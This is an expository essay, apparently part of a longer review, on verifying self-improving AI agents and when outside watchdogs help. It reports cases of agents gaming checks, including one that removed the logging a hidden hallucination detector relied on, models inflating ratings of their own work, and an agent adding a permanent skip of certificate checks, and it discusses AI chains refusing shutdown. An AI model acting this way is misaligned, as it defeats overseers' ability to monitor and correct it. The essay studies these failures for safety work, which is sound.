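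Guo and colleagues also proved a limit on any check that uses only what the agent can see:

false acceptance rate + false rejection rate ≥ 1 − D

D measures how well the visible evidence separates good successors from bad ones. If the most revealing pattern in the test results appears for 60% of good successors and 40% of bad ones, D is 0.2, and at least one of the two error rates must be 40% or more. A second checker that uses the same evidence has the same limit. To do better, it needs evidence that separates good from bad more clearly, such as results from games the agent has never played.

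### Benchmarks in place of proof

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a system that drops the original Gödel machine's demand for proof and tests its rewrites on programming tasks instead. Its agents are programs that fix bugs in software, using a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that never changes. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
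2. Another model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of problems. If it works, it can join the archive and become a parent.

The agents can edit their own code, but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The main experiment used tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software bugs.

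Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analysed the system's public logs. The first agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks, and the best agent after 80 attempts solved 50%. When the first agent wrote every change, instead of each parent changing itself, the best agent solved 39%. In a third version, every working agent replaced its parent regardless of its score, and the best agent solved 23%.

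This third version is close to a generator with no checker, since the only requirement was that the new agent still worked. It hardly improved. However, it was run only once, and it also lacked the archive that lets the main system return to older agents.

The 50% figure probably overstates the improvement a little. The final score came from the same benchmark used to choose parents, and each agent was evaluated only once. The best of many such scores usually includes some luck. Pu and colleagues report a similar result for another system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which went from 17% to a peak of 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks over 15 edits to its own code.

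One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains wasn't real. Pu and colleagues recount that its developers ran an experiment on tool hallucination, in which an agent claims to have used a tool that it never ran. A hidden detector checked the agents' logs for this fault. One new agent removed the logging that the detector needed, without fixing the fault. The agents couldn't see the detector, but they controlled the logs it read, just as the warehouse program controlled the list of closed aisles that its sealed watchdog read.

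### Whether rewrites fix the failures that prompted them

The scores could have risen without the agents understanding their failures, since the agents might have made changes more or less at random and benchmark testing then identified the ones that happened to help. Rong He could test this because the Darwin Gödel Machine chose at random which failed task to show the agent. If seeing a failure helps an agent fix it, the new agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed.

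Changes to the agents did not fix the task that had prompted them more often than they fixed other tasks. Of 145 usable changes, 12 (8.3%) fixed the task that had prompted them, while the new agents solved 11.6% of the other tasks their parents had failed. The difference could be chance, but the test had an 89% probability of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points for the task that prompted the change.

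The changes may still have been useful. They were meant to be general improvements, and a change that helped equally with every failed task would show no advantage on the chosen one. But a typical change fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain was 1.1 percentage points.

He then simulated the system with changes that were equally likely to help or hurt, keeping its rules for selecting parents. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, almost exactly the real result. Selection alone could explain the whole improvement, but it may not, because he set the size of the simulated changes from the same logs. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a check can produce large gains even when the generator's changes produce almost none on average.

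The generator did affect how often an attempt produced a working agent. When agents edited their own code, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench succeeded, and this share rose during the run. When the original agent made all the edits, the share was 33%, falling from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. An unchanging editor may become less able to change code as the code moves away from what the editor was built for.

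In a separate experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, saw one question it had failed, along with the correct answer, and then rewrote its own instructions for answering 180 questions. This time seeing the failure helped. The model fixed 52% of the questions it had seen, compared with 27% of its other failures. But its score fell by 19 percentage points, because on average it fixed about ten wrong answers and broke about 44 correct ones. More than half of the broken answers were cut off, lacked a final answer or used the wrong format. Many of the rewrites had changed the instruction that controlled these things.

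After He added three bad rules to the instructions, creating an identifiable fault to repair, the rewrites raised the score by 5.4 points.

In a second study, he prevented the model from changing the format instruction and measured the results on 240 questions used for neither feedback nor selection. Changes to good instructions now lowered accuracy by at most one point on average. He also had the model make eight rewrites in a row, keeping each one only if its score on a separate set of questions didn't fall. Accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points when the instructions contained a bad rule, but by less than one point when they were already good. The check prevented large losses, but the model found nothing to improve apart from the bad rule.

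### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parent agents largely by their own scores, but an agent that scores well may not produce good successors. In He's analysis of the logs, changes made by higher-scoring agents didn't bring larger gains.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), instead rates an agent by its whole family. If agent A solves 40% of its tasks and its descendants average 35%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 45%, the machine would usually continue from B's family. It estimates each family's success rate, accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate, and sometimes tries a family with few results in case it is better.

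The machine's developers also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of every family would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine. In practice, the machine has to estimate those values from the descendants it has already built. These estimates are more relevant than a single score, because a change that helps now but makes later improvements harder will lower the value of the agent that made it. But they still depend on how the descendants perform on a benchmark, so a fault that the benchmark can't detect won't lower the estimated value of a family that passes it on.

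### Self-correction before and after better models

Earlier researchers studied a simpler version of the question, whether a language model can improve its answer by reviewing it. Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), found that models couldn't do this reliably without outside feedback. Pu and colleagues note that a model that acts on unreliable judgments of its own work can replace correct answers with wrong ones.

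Researchers also linked self-improvement to the gap between a model's ability to generate answers and its ability to verify them. A model gains from choosing among its own answers only if, like any other checker, it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

More recently, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, which improved their results on some tasks. This method still needs something to mark the answers, but the outside feedback comes during training. Coding agents such as SICA can also run their programs and see the results, which gives them far more information than rereading an answer.

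But better models haven't removed the problem. GPT-5.5 is much more capable than the models in the 2024 study, and it still gave itself perfect scores for players that did worse than random. Pu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Song, Cai and Zhao in which a model's reviews of generated code became more favourable as the code got worse.

The danger is greater if the agent can change what counts as passing. Pu and colleagues describe another experiment in which agents revised their skills along with the measures used to judge them. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points, one measure for judging reports passed almost everything. A separate skill score rose at the same time, so someone watching only that score would have thought the agents were improving.

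Agents can help write better tests if something outside the agents judges the tests. A method called TeSearch looks for small sets of tests that catch deliberate changes to a program. On one coding agent, its tests rejected 59.9% of revisions that altered the agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the project's ordinary tests. They still missed two in five of those revisions, and they wrongly rejected 4% of revisions that left its behaviour unchanged.

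### Safety can get worse while performance improves

Most of these tests measured how well agents did their tasks, but an agent can improve at its tasks while becoming less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that even agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time, could become less safe. Some did so as they accumulated memories of earlier tasks, and others introduced security holes when they created or reused tools.

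In *SEABench* (2026), Pu and colleagues test whether self-modification caused a safety failure. An agent first works through a series of ordinary tasks, during which it may change its instructions, memory and tools. The researchers then turn self-modification off and give the agent a safety test. They count a failure only if an earlier change contributed to it and an agent that never modified itself doesn't fail in the same way. They report finding agents whose changes helped with the earlier tasks but later led to safety failures. Because they deliberately searched for such cases, the results show that these failures happen, but not how often they would happen in ordinary use.

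Changes that look harmless can make an agent less safe. In a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, an agent that used GPT-4o to browse the web kept memories of previous tasks, while the model itself stayed the same. Memories of completing harmless tasks made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions. Memories of refusing harmful requests made unsafe actions rarer, but the agent also refused more legitimate requests. A checker that counted only unsafe actions would have approved the second change because it didn't measure those extra refusals.

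A faulty test can also leave lasting damage. Roesner and Kohno (2026) experimented with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent improves another and can rewrite its own method for doing so. They added benchmark tasks that involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally don't trust. In response, the improving agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks. They kept doing so even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark, which gave them no reason to remove the instruction.

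Safety can also improve if the check measures it. A method called ReSI accepts the version of a model with the largest gain in safety, provided that version still helps with harmless requests and follows instructions well enough. ReSI compares both abilities with those of the initial model, which prevents small losses from adding up over several rounds. Its developers tried it on four models, but none went through more than three accepted rounds.

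### From a hundred steps to thousands

All of these experiments were short. The lengths below come from the experiments already described and from two others that Pu and colleagues review, Agent Plasticity and MASS:

| Experiment | What changed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MASS | The agent's workflows and the model itself | 2 cycles |
| Guo and colleagues' main experiment | A game player and its tests | 10 rounds |
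| SICA | The agent's code, prompts and tools | 15 edits |
| Agent Plasticity | Tools, skills and notes | 20 or 40 rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | 80 attempts |
| Hyperagents | Two agents' code, including the method of improvement | 100 iterations |

These numbers are not counts of generations. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 attempts produced a working agent, and those agents formed a branching family tree, so the longest line of descent from the first agent can have had at most about 40 steps.

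Short runs can show that a design is unreliable, because one bad failure in ten steps is enough, but they can't show that it's reliable over thousands. Even 100 steps without a failure would leave open a failure rate of up to about 3% per step, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent would have almost no chance of completing 1,000 steps. To be 95% confident that the risk of failure over 1,000 steps was below 1%, researchers would need about 300 separate runs of that length without a failure.

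A check that works for ten rounds may stop working later. SEAL gives the agent one bit of information about the hidden audit per round, which is very little after ten rounds but could add up to 10,000 bits after ten thousand. SEAL also compares each player with the previous one, so small permitted losses can accumulate. If each player may score up to 5% below the previous one, the score could fall by 40% in ten rounds.

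In most of these experiments, the language model that writes the changes stays the same. A bad edit can damage an agent's tools or instructions, but the next edit still comes from an undamaged model. A system that also retrains its model could lose some of the judgment it needs to notice the damage. MASS retrains its model and uses the new version to judge later work, but two cycles are too few to show whether its judgment would stay reliable.

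The gains are as hard to extrapolate as the risks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, He found that the average effect of a change fell by 2.1 percentage points every ten generations. The average gain was only 1.1 points to begin with, so a decline at that rate would soon make the average change harmful. The system would then depend even more on its benchmark to find the changes that still help.

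## When an outside watchdog is useful and when it is redundant

In most of those experiments, the benchmark served as a watchdog because researchers ran it and the agents couldn't change it. Researchers disagree about whether a much more capable agent would need one. Some want part of the system to stay fixed while the rest improves. Others think a competent agent could judge its successors itself, or that nobody should build an agent that needs a watchdog to restrain it.

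### Keeping the goal outside the program

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls an agent steadfast if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long time. Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, sketched a design for a steadfast agent that could still improve itself radically. The title comes from a friend's remark that such an agent needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals. He later called the design GOLEM. It works roughly like this:

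1. A Tester compares candidate Predictors, which are programs that estimate what would happen if a given program controlled the agent. It scores each Predictor by how well it would have predicted events already in the agent's records.
2. A Searcher looks for a new program to control the agent. The best Predictor estimates the results of each candidate, and a Goal Evaluator scores how well those results fulfil the goal.
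3. A Metaprogram installs the candidate with the best expected score. It also uses the Searcher to find better Predictors and better Searchers.

The controlling program, the Predictor and the Searcher can all change, while the Tester and the Metaprogram stay fixed. In the 2010 version, the Goal Evaluator sits outside the agent, and the goal includes preserving this whole arrangement. Goertzel thought one could probably prove that the agent would preserve it, provided the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He didn't complete a proof. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) gave what he called an informal but careful argument.

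The Tester is a weak point because it scores Predictors only against past records. If no aisle in the warehouse's records ever closed during a shift, a Predictor could have a perfect score and still be wrong about the planner that reads the list once a day. The Searcher makes this worse, since it favours planners whose results the Predictor overrates. GOLEM can correct such mistakes afterwards, which is good enough for accidents the warehouse can survive. Once the robot has driven into a closed aisle, the accident is in the records, and the Tester will mark down any Predictor that would not have predicted it.

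Goertzel was more worried about the Goal Evaluator, which has to apply the spirit of the original goals as the world changes. He admitted that his design moves most of the difficulty to this component. If engineers built the Goal Evaluator on the same plan, it would need its own evaluator, a "Chinese grandparent", and the series would have to end with something else, such as a person or hard-wired code.

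Goertzel has some sympathy with a commenter's objection that any goal more specific than survival would eventually break down in a changing environment. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he compared a fixed GOLEM with an adaptive one, in which everything can change. He expected the fixed version to be easier to prove safe and the adaptive one to learn better. He also found it peculiar to bind an advanced system forever to requirements written by much less intelligent beings. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he looked for designs whose goals stay stable or change only in moderation.

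### A chain of AIs leading back to people

A human evaluator may soon be unable to follow what the agent is doing. Armstrong (2008), in *Chaining God*, proposed putting a chain of gradually less intelligent AIs between the most advanced AI and its human overseers. People understand the least intelligent AI well enough to trust it, and each AI checks the next more intelligent one.

People still decide what the AI should value. The AI works out where a proposed moral system would lead, and people judge whether they would accept the result. Stuart Armstrong thought this suited human abilities, because we are often unable to foresee the consequences of a decision but good at judging them once we see them. This is another version of the claim that checking is easier than generating. The arrangement is vulnerable to selective evidence, since people can only judge the consequences that the AI describes.

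AI Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining* summarises the plan's rules for failure. If any AI in the chain reports that it or another AI is untrustworthy, people collect diagnostic information and start again from the beginning. They also start again if an AI passes its checks but behaves badly. If the chain refuses to let people shut it down, they can only negotiate. If it breaks without anyone noticing, humanity is probably doomed.

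Starting again after a false alarm adds to the number of AIs people must build. Suppose the chain needs 20 AIs and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. People would have to build about 36 AIs, on average, to complete it. They could make each step half as big, so that each AI understands the next one better, but the chain would need 40 AIs. At the same false alarm rate, they would have to build about 136 on average.

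Smaller steps may not reduce the risk of an unnoticed break either. If each of 20 checks has a 1% chance of missing a fault that breaks the chain, the total risk is about 18%. With 40 checks at 0.5% each, it is still about 18%. Halving the size of each step doubles the number of checks, so it reduces the total risk only if it cuts the risk at each check by more than half.

The plan can stop partway and still be useful. If an AI reports that the chain is holding back further progress, people can accept the limit and keep the most advanced AI they have reason to trust. They could instead go on with an AI they can't trust, and competition might push them to, but that would give up the protection at the point where the AI is most powerful.

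### Who verifies the verifier?

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) describes an infinite regress of verifiers. A proof is only as trustworthy as the verifier that checked it, and that verifier needs another to check it. Every chain of verifiers therefore ends with one that nobody has checked, usually a single human, whose brain nobody knows how to verify. A verifier that checks itself doesn't solve the problem, because a bug might make it report that it is correct. Yampolskiy concluded that AI is unverifiable and so potentially unsafe.

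This rules out little besides certainty. Yampolskiy himself says that more checking makes errors less likely, and that methods such as probabilistic verification should provide as much assurance as we are willing to spend resources on. Suppose a small proof checker has a 10% chance of containing a serious bug, and each independent reviewer would find the bug 80% of the time. If three reviewers find nothing, the chance of a serious bug falls to about 0.09%.

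The regress of verifiers checking verifiers does little harm if each verifier is easier to check than the thing it verifies and the reviewers don't share a blind spot. It is a serious problem when each verifier is as complicated as the agent.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argued that having one AGI supervise another doesn't escape the regress. If the supervisor is weaker than the AI it watches, it sees only part of that AI's behaviour, and some self-modification will break the safety rule in the part it doesn't see. If the supervisor is just as powerful and also modifies itself, no algorithm can guarantee in advance that it will remain a good supervisor. Adding another supervisor leaves the same problem one level higher.

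But engineers can avoid both assumptions. The weak supervisor in the proof judges an AI only by its behaviour on a set of inputs chosen in advance, but a checker that examines a proof about the AI's code isn't limited to those inputs. The strong supervisor rewrites itself, which a watchdog doesn't have to do. A system is Turing-complete if it can run any program given enough time and memory, and this doesn't require intelligence, since nearly every programming language is Turing-complete. So Gumbau Mezquita's claim that an adequate supervisor must be Turing-complete doesn't support the further conclusion that it must be an AGI.

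The result does show that a safety certificate for an AI's current version can't, in general, cover its successors. Someone has to check each new version, and the AI has to wait for the verdict. This is just generate-and-check, though Gumbau Mezquita treats the waiting as a major sacrifice.

### Whether a competent agent needs supervision

In his Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano doubted that safe self-improvement needed much special attention. He imagined an agent that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. When this agent considers building a successor, the successor's value is just one more thing to estimate, and the agent won't predictably overrate or underrate it. If the agent's beliefs are also well calibrated, it will make sensible trade-offs between caution and speed.

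Christiano also thought it was more realistic to talk about tens of rewrites than a billion. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then the AI can redo its makers' earlier work much better than they did it. With so few changes, each one can be much less reliable. To keep the total risk below 1%, each of 30 changes can have about a one in 3,000 chance of failing, compared with one in 100 billion for each of a billion changes.

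Each of those 30 changes could contain thousands of small edits. Christiano answered that the failures of related edits are highly correlated, so the risk doesn't grow in proportion to their number. He was also less concerned about ordinary bugs, which tests tend to reveal, than about bugs that conceal themselves. Such a bug would have to leave the successor working almost exactly as intended while changing what it was trying to achieve. He thought it was much easier to avoid this kind of bug than to avoid bugs altogether.

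As a further protection, Christiano suggested that earlier versions of the agent could monitor their successors, including the calculations a successor would need to decide when to deceive them. He was therefore open to watchdogs, but he claimed that an agent with human-level judgment could work out for itself what checks it needed.

That is probably true of an agent that fits his description, but the description assumes that the agent has the right values, which is one of the main things people would want a watchdog to check. An agent that reasons as well as we do would also have our weaknesses. Aircraft designers benefit from inspection even though they are at least as competent as their inspectors. A human-level agent might decide that it would benefit too, and ask for an outside checker.

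### An agent that shouldn't need restraining

Yudkowsky thought that a design which needs a watchdog to stop it is already faulty. According to his murder pill argument, an agent with good goals wouldn't want to make the change that the watchdog is there to prevent. If the agent does want to make it, the watchdog has to stop an opponent that may become more intelligent with every rewrite.

*Chinese Parent Theorem* quotes the property he hoped to prove: the AI would try to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and would provably preserve "this entire property (including this clause)" when it modified itself. An agent that really had this property would not need a Chinese parent to remind it of its goals.

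An outside watchdog is useful because engineers don't know whether their agent can reliably generate good successors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a design is bad. A watchdog that would catch half of all bad designs reduces the risk of accepting one to 5%. If the design is good, the watchdog does no harm apart from false rejections and delay.

However, a watchdog can make engineers careless. If they relied on it to justify a quicker design with a 25% chance of being bad, the risk would be 12.5%, which is higher than the original design's risk without a watchdog. I think this is the best argument for Yudkowsky's rule as design advice: engineers should build the agent as though no watchdog existed, then add one anyway. If the watchdog ever has to block something dangerous, they should treat that as evidence against the design, and not just let the generator try again.

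### Easy checks and incomprehensible successors

A watchdog is most useful when the generator is unreliable and the property is easy to check. A program that mutates planners at random will produce many dangerous ones, but comparing a route with the current list of closed aisles takes a fraction of a second. A separate checker is worth having in this case, but it only has to be outside the agent if the agent might damage it, even by accident.

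The same watchdog adds little if it shares the generator's blind spot. Armstrong's chain is especially vulnerable to this because each AI might pass its mistaken assumptions on to the AI that it helps to build and then checks. If twenty AIs in the chain all believe that aisles close only between shifts, none of them will catch the mistake. A warehouse worker who has seen an aisle close at noon would be a better watchdog than any of them, even without knowing anything about planning.

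The watchdog can reject any successor it can't understand, which is safe but may end all progress. It can instead check only the successor's results, which is enough for the warehouse robot's routes.

Checking results is much less useful when the harm takes years to appear or looks like success at first. Suppose a successor redesigns the warehouse in a way that no engineer can follow. Inspectors could count the parcels it delivers in the first month, but they couldn't tell whether the new shelves will collapse in the tenth year. They would have to ask for a proof or a simpler design, or allow only changes that they can undo. If the successor can offer none of these, a watchdog can't help determine whether the redesign is safe to approve.

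### When the agent has the wrong goals

An agent with the wrong goals may be excellent at checking its successors. It will reject any successor that would pursue different goals, including the right ones, so making its judgment more reliable only makes the wrong goals more likely to persist.

A self-improving agent might refuse to build successors at all. Salib (2026) argues in *AI will not want to self improve* that an AI has much the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI. He adds that some AIs might not recognise the danger, and that others might solve the problem of aligning a successor and then improve themselves without this risk. If he is right, some dangerous agents will hold themselves back for a while. But an agent that has learned to build successors loyal to its own goals no longer has this reason to hold back, and people would still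 face the danger of a more capable AI.

In this case, an outside watchdog can catch errors that no amount of self-checking can, if it has a separate source of information about what people want. It is most useful early on, while people can still understand the agent and it can't yet hide much from them. Inspecting the first agent could prevent an error that all its descendants would otherwise inherit.

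### An alarm without a brake

Some watchdogs can detect a fault but can't do anything about it. Suppose the warehouse program replaces its planner every minute and an inspection takes an hour. By the time the inspectors find a fault in one planner, the program has installed about 60 more, and each may have been built from the faulty one. Gumbau Mezquita points out that such a gap exists whenever a system starts running its new version before the inspection is finished.

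The simplest remedy is to go back to generate-and-check, so that a new planner can't control the robot until the inspectors approve it. This still requires hardware that the agent can't bypass and an old planner that is safe to keep using. It also doesn't work when a program has to act before the inspectors can respond, such as when it must react to a fire and approval takes an hour.

An alarm alone is better than nothing when the damage is reversible. If inspectors find that parcels are slowly going to the wrong shelves, they can restore last week's planner and put the parcels back. The alarm is nearly useless if the first bad successor can prevent people from restoring its predecessor. For that situation, Armstrong could suggest only negotiation.

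### Spending the same effort on the generator

A watchdog costs time and good successors as well as money, so it should have to compete with improvements to the generator. Suppose the warehouse generator takes nine days to write a planner, and one planner in 1,000 is bad. For the same money, engineers could either reduce that to one in 4,000 or build a watchdog that passes 10% of bad planners and 90% of good ones. The watchdog takes a day to review each planner, and the generator waits for the verdict. Over 900 days, the results would be:

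| | Better generator | Watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| Planners proposed | 100 | 90 |
| Good planners installed | about 100 | about 81 |
| Bad planners installed, on average | 0.025 | 0.009 |

The watchdog lets through about a third as many bad planners, but the warehouse loses 19 good ones. Assuming all good planners are equally valuable, the watchdog is the better choice only if a bad planner does more than about 1,200 times as much harm as a good one does good. That is plausible if a bad planner could kill someone, but very unlikely if it would only make the robot late.

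If blind spots led the watchdog to pass more than about 28% of bad planners, the better generator would win on both counts. The engineers would therefore want to know what kinds of mistake the generator makes before deciding. They should fix the generator if most of its bad planners come from one known bug, and build the watchdog if the mistakes are varied and hard to predict but easy to recognise.

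They can also reduce the delay. If the generator starts on its next planner during the review, the warehouse loses only about ten good planners over the 900 days, though some of the generator's work may be wasted when the watchdog rejects a planner. Reviewing changes in batches also helps. In his essay, Christiano estimates that saving up small changes until they add up to a 30% improvement slows progress by less than 25%.

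### Models that help build their successors

AI developers use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, so they face a similar choice. A developer might want to know how much of this work its models are doing, since that affects how much of it people still understand. A model's rating of its own contribution to each task would have the same weakness as a test that an agent writes for itself.

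Outside raters could check this with fairly little effort. By judging a random sample of 400 tasks without seeing the model's ratings, they could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share of all tasks they would credit to the model. The developer would learn how much it had delegated, but not whether the model had done the work well or left a fault in its successor.

Finding such a fault requires evaluating the successor itself. Testing it just before its public release may protect customers, but by then it could have spent months inside the company helping to build the next model. To prevent that, evaluators would have to examine each model before the developer's researchers start using it.

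Evaluators working inside the company would be in a better position to do this. They could read training records and incident reports, and question the people who built the model. But they would depend on the company for access, and if it could overrule or dismiss them, they could warn of a problem but not stop it. The right to publish their findings would give them some influence, because customers and governments could then respond. They should also avoid relying on the company's own models to read the records, since those models might overlook faults they had helped create.

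Even evaluators with full access and a veto need enough time to use them. If a proper evaluation takes a month and the company replaces its internal model every week, the company will have to wait for the evaluators or use models that nobody outside has checked.
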